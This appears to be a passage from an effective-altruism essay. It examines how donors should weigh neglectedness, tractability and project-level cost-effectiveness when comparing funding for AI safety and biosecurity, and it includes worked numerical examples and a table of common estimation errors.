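If other funders give at random, or follow values unrelated to the donor's, n carries no information about u. The expected value of u is then zero, and expected marginal value rises with neglectedness at rate p. This is the usual argument for favouring small fields.

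If other funders share some of the donor's values and know things the donor doesn't, they will have put more money where u is high. A small budget then suggests a low u, and the rate becomes

p + E[u | n, p] + n × (change in E[u | n, p] as n rises)

The last term is negative, and on average the whole expression is below p. The expression is zero if the other funders are rational, fully informed and share all the donor's values. Under those conditions, including causes with no funding makes the relationship negative, because a cause would go unfunded only if it didn't deserve funding.

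For example, suppose two causes look equally good, so p is 1 for both, but one has $100 million and the other $10 million. If funding is random, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller cause. If the difference in budgets suggests that u is +0.4 for the larger cause and −0.4 for the smaller, the advantage falls to 4.3 times. At +0.82 and −0.82, it disappears.

AI and biosecurity don't look equally important, so the warning depends on whether a field gets less than its apparent importance would justify. With logarithmic returns, fully informed funders would spend in proportion to r × ε. A user who believes the two fields are equally tractable and the risk ratio is 10 would expect a gap of 10. A simple way to allow for other people's judgement is to give it a weight w between 0 and 1:

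AI dollar ÷ biosecurity dollar = (10 ÷ gap)^(1−w)

At a gap of 30, biosecurity leads by 3 if the user ignores other funders' judgement (w = 0). The lead falls to 1.7 if the user gives that judgement half the weight, and disappears if the user trusts it completely.

Coefficient Giving's gap is only 5.4, so here the argument favours biosecurity. Its staff gave biosecurity more than a risk ratio of 10 and equal tractability would justify. If they know more than the user, their choice is evidence that biosecurity is more tractable, or the biological risk larger, than the user thought, and AI's lead falls from 1.9 to 1.4 at w = 0.5. The selection problem therefore counts against whichever field has less money than the user's own figures predict, which is not always biosecurity.

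### Reasons for neglect that have nothing to do with impact

The same post also describes a way to keep using neglectedness. A donor can look for something that lowers a cause's funding but is unrelated to how much good the money would do, such as a difference in values. The donor estimates how strongly that difference affects funding across many causes, predicts each cause's neglectedness from it, and uses the prediction in place of the actual figure. Since the difference in values is unrelated to u, expected marginal value again rises at the full rate p, with no discount for what other funders might know. *Neglectedness is not enough* states the more general condition that neglect is a useful sign only when its cause is independent of a problem's relevance and tractability.

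For existential risk, the obvious difference is that most funders give little weight to future generations. *Everything is neglected* suggests looking for beneficiaries at the edge of a donor's circle of concern, who tend to receive less. But this applies to both AI safety and biosecurity. It helps explain why the two fields are small compared with hospitals, for example, but not why one is smaller than the other.

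The comparison needs a reason that affects the two fields differently. Tyler John's suspicion that people choose AI for status and career prospects would qualify. The source of the money might too, if people who got rich from AI companies prefer to give to AI causes because they know the subject. Caution about sharing dangerous biological ideas is a mixed case, because it makes fundraising harder, which is unrelated to impact, but also makes research harder, which does affect impact.

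A large funder's exit needs the same scrutiny. When the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security, private funding fell by about a third. If it left because its board wanted to work on something else, the next donor can accept the full estimated increase in marginal value. But if it left because the grants were achieving little, its exit is also evidence of low tractability. A donor may learn more by asking former staff and grantees why the foundation left than by refining the budget figures.

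*Neglectedness is not enough* adds that the response to neglect should depend on its cause. If biosecurity is short of people because AI jobs carry more prestige, funding recruitment and better-paid senior posts addresses the cause, while another round of small research grants may not.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Most mistakes in these calculations leave a visible sign.

| Error | Sign |
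|---|---|
| Wide risk, narrow spending | Work left out of the spending count could also reduce the risk |
| Unlike samples of spending | The two totals cover different years, countries or kinds of funder |
| Neglectedness counted twice | The reason given for high tractability is that few people work on the problem |
| Average value used as marginal value | Someone divided a whole programme's benefit by its whole cost |
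| Tractability carried over from another scale | The score has no unit, or its source counted spending differently |
| Averages of logarithmic scores | The analyst averaged points before converting them to ordinary numbers |
| Averages of ratios | The winner changes when the fields swap places in the fraction |
| A padded problem | Importance grew when the definition widened, but the planned work stayed the same |

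The mismatch between risk and spending often goes unnoticed in the common claim that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI while hardly anyone works on safety. The claim may be true of technical research aimed at preventing catastrophe, but not of all work that reduces accidents and misuse of any kind.

80,000 Hours warns that the informal version of its framework can lead to double counting. In the starting case above, counting neglectedness twice divides AI safety's lead by the gap a second time, which turns a 1.9-fold lead for AI safety into a 2.9-fold lead for biosecurity. This has the same effect as raising η from 1 to 2 without justification. The fix is to ask how much of the problem doubling the field's resources would solve, without considering how small the field is.

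Tractability scores are hard to reuse because organisations change their definitions. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation announced that it would now count only resources meant to solve a problem, not those that might help by accident. Anyone who combines an old score with a new spending count will misjudge the field. If the change cuts recorded spending from $1 billion to $50 million, for example, the field will look 20 times better than it is.

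*Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* explains that analysts often score each factor on a logarithmic scale and add the scores, although the product of the underlying numbers is what matters. Averaging such scores amounts to taking a geometric mean, which understates the expected risk most for the fields with the most uncertain risks, probably including AI.

No calculation will reveal the error of judging a field only by whether it receives less than it "should". *Everything is neglected* points out that nearly every cause does, so calling a field underfunded in that sense doesn't help anyone choose. Donors have to compare the field with something else they might fund, and the comparison is more informative when the categories are narrower, such as pathogen detection and AI evaluations rather than biosecurity and AI.

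### Estimating projects instead of fields

Narrowing the categories far enough leads to individual projects. Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, describes the framework as an alternative to straight cost-effectiveness calculations for cases where those are impractical. Where they are practical, a donor can skip the returns curve and estimate

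risk removed per dollar = chance of success × risk removed if it succeeds × chance that nobody else would have paid ÷ cost

Suppose a $20 million biosecurity project has a 30% chance of working, would remove a twentieth of the 2% biological risk if it works, and has a 60% chance of going unfunded otherwise. On average, it removes 0.0009 percentage points of risk per $1 million. A $5 million AI project has a 5% chance of working, would remove a fiftieth of the 20% AI risk if it works, and has a 75% chance of going unfunded otherwise. It removes an average of 0.003 points per $1 million, over three times as much. The two fields were tied at 0.004 points per $1 million in the running example, but a donor choosing between these two projects should fund the AI one regardless of how the fields compare.

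Project estimates also avoid arguments about how to define a problem. In the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Fin pointed out that people tend to define problems so that they look mostly unsolved, which led another reader to favour comparing specific projects over loosely defined causes. A separate comment cited the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser, who said that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. A single ε for AI safety averages the harmful projects with the useful ones, so a donor who can tell them apart should expect to do better than the average.

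A donor should use the project estimate instead of the field estimate when they have real proposals from both fields and can check their costs, and when each project is too small to move its field far along the curve. This approach suits stockpiles and detection systems because suppliers can quote prices for them. The case for it is stronger if projects within a field differ more than the fields do, a condition that is easy to meet because the starting case puts AI safety ahead by only 1.9.

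Field estimates are still useful for decisions made before any proposals exist, such as which specialists a foundation should hire or what subject a student should study. They also suit very large budgets, which will fund all of today's proposals and then work nobody has thought of yet.

Project estimates can also mislead when they average cost per unit of good. Suppose a $10 million project is equally likely to remove 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percentage points of risk. The cost of removing 0.01 points is then $100 million, $10 million or $1 million, which averages $37 million. But the project removes 0.037 points on average, which works out to $2.7 million per 0.01 points. When the budget is fixed, averaging risk removed per $1 million avoids this mistake.

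The other hazard is that the project with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. If ten projects are equally good and each estimate is typically off by a factor of two or three, the best-looking one will appear nearly five times as good as it is. The donor can correct for this by starting from an estimate for the whole field. If the real differences between projects are about as large as the errors in the estimates, the donor should move only halfway from the field's figure towards the project's, on a logarithmic scale. If a dollar to the project looks nine times as good as the field's typical dollar, the donor should then treat it as about three times as good. If it looks fifty times as good, the donor should also ask why nobody has funded the project.
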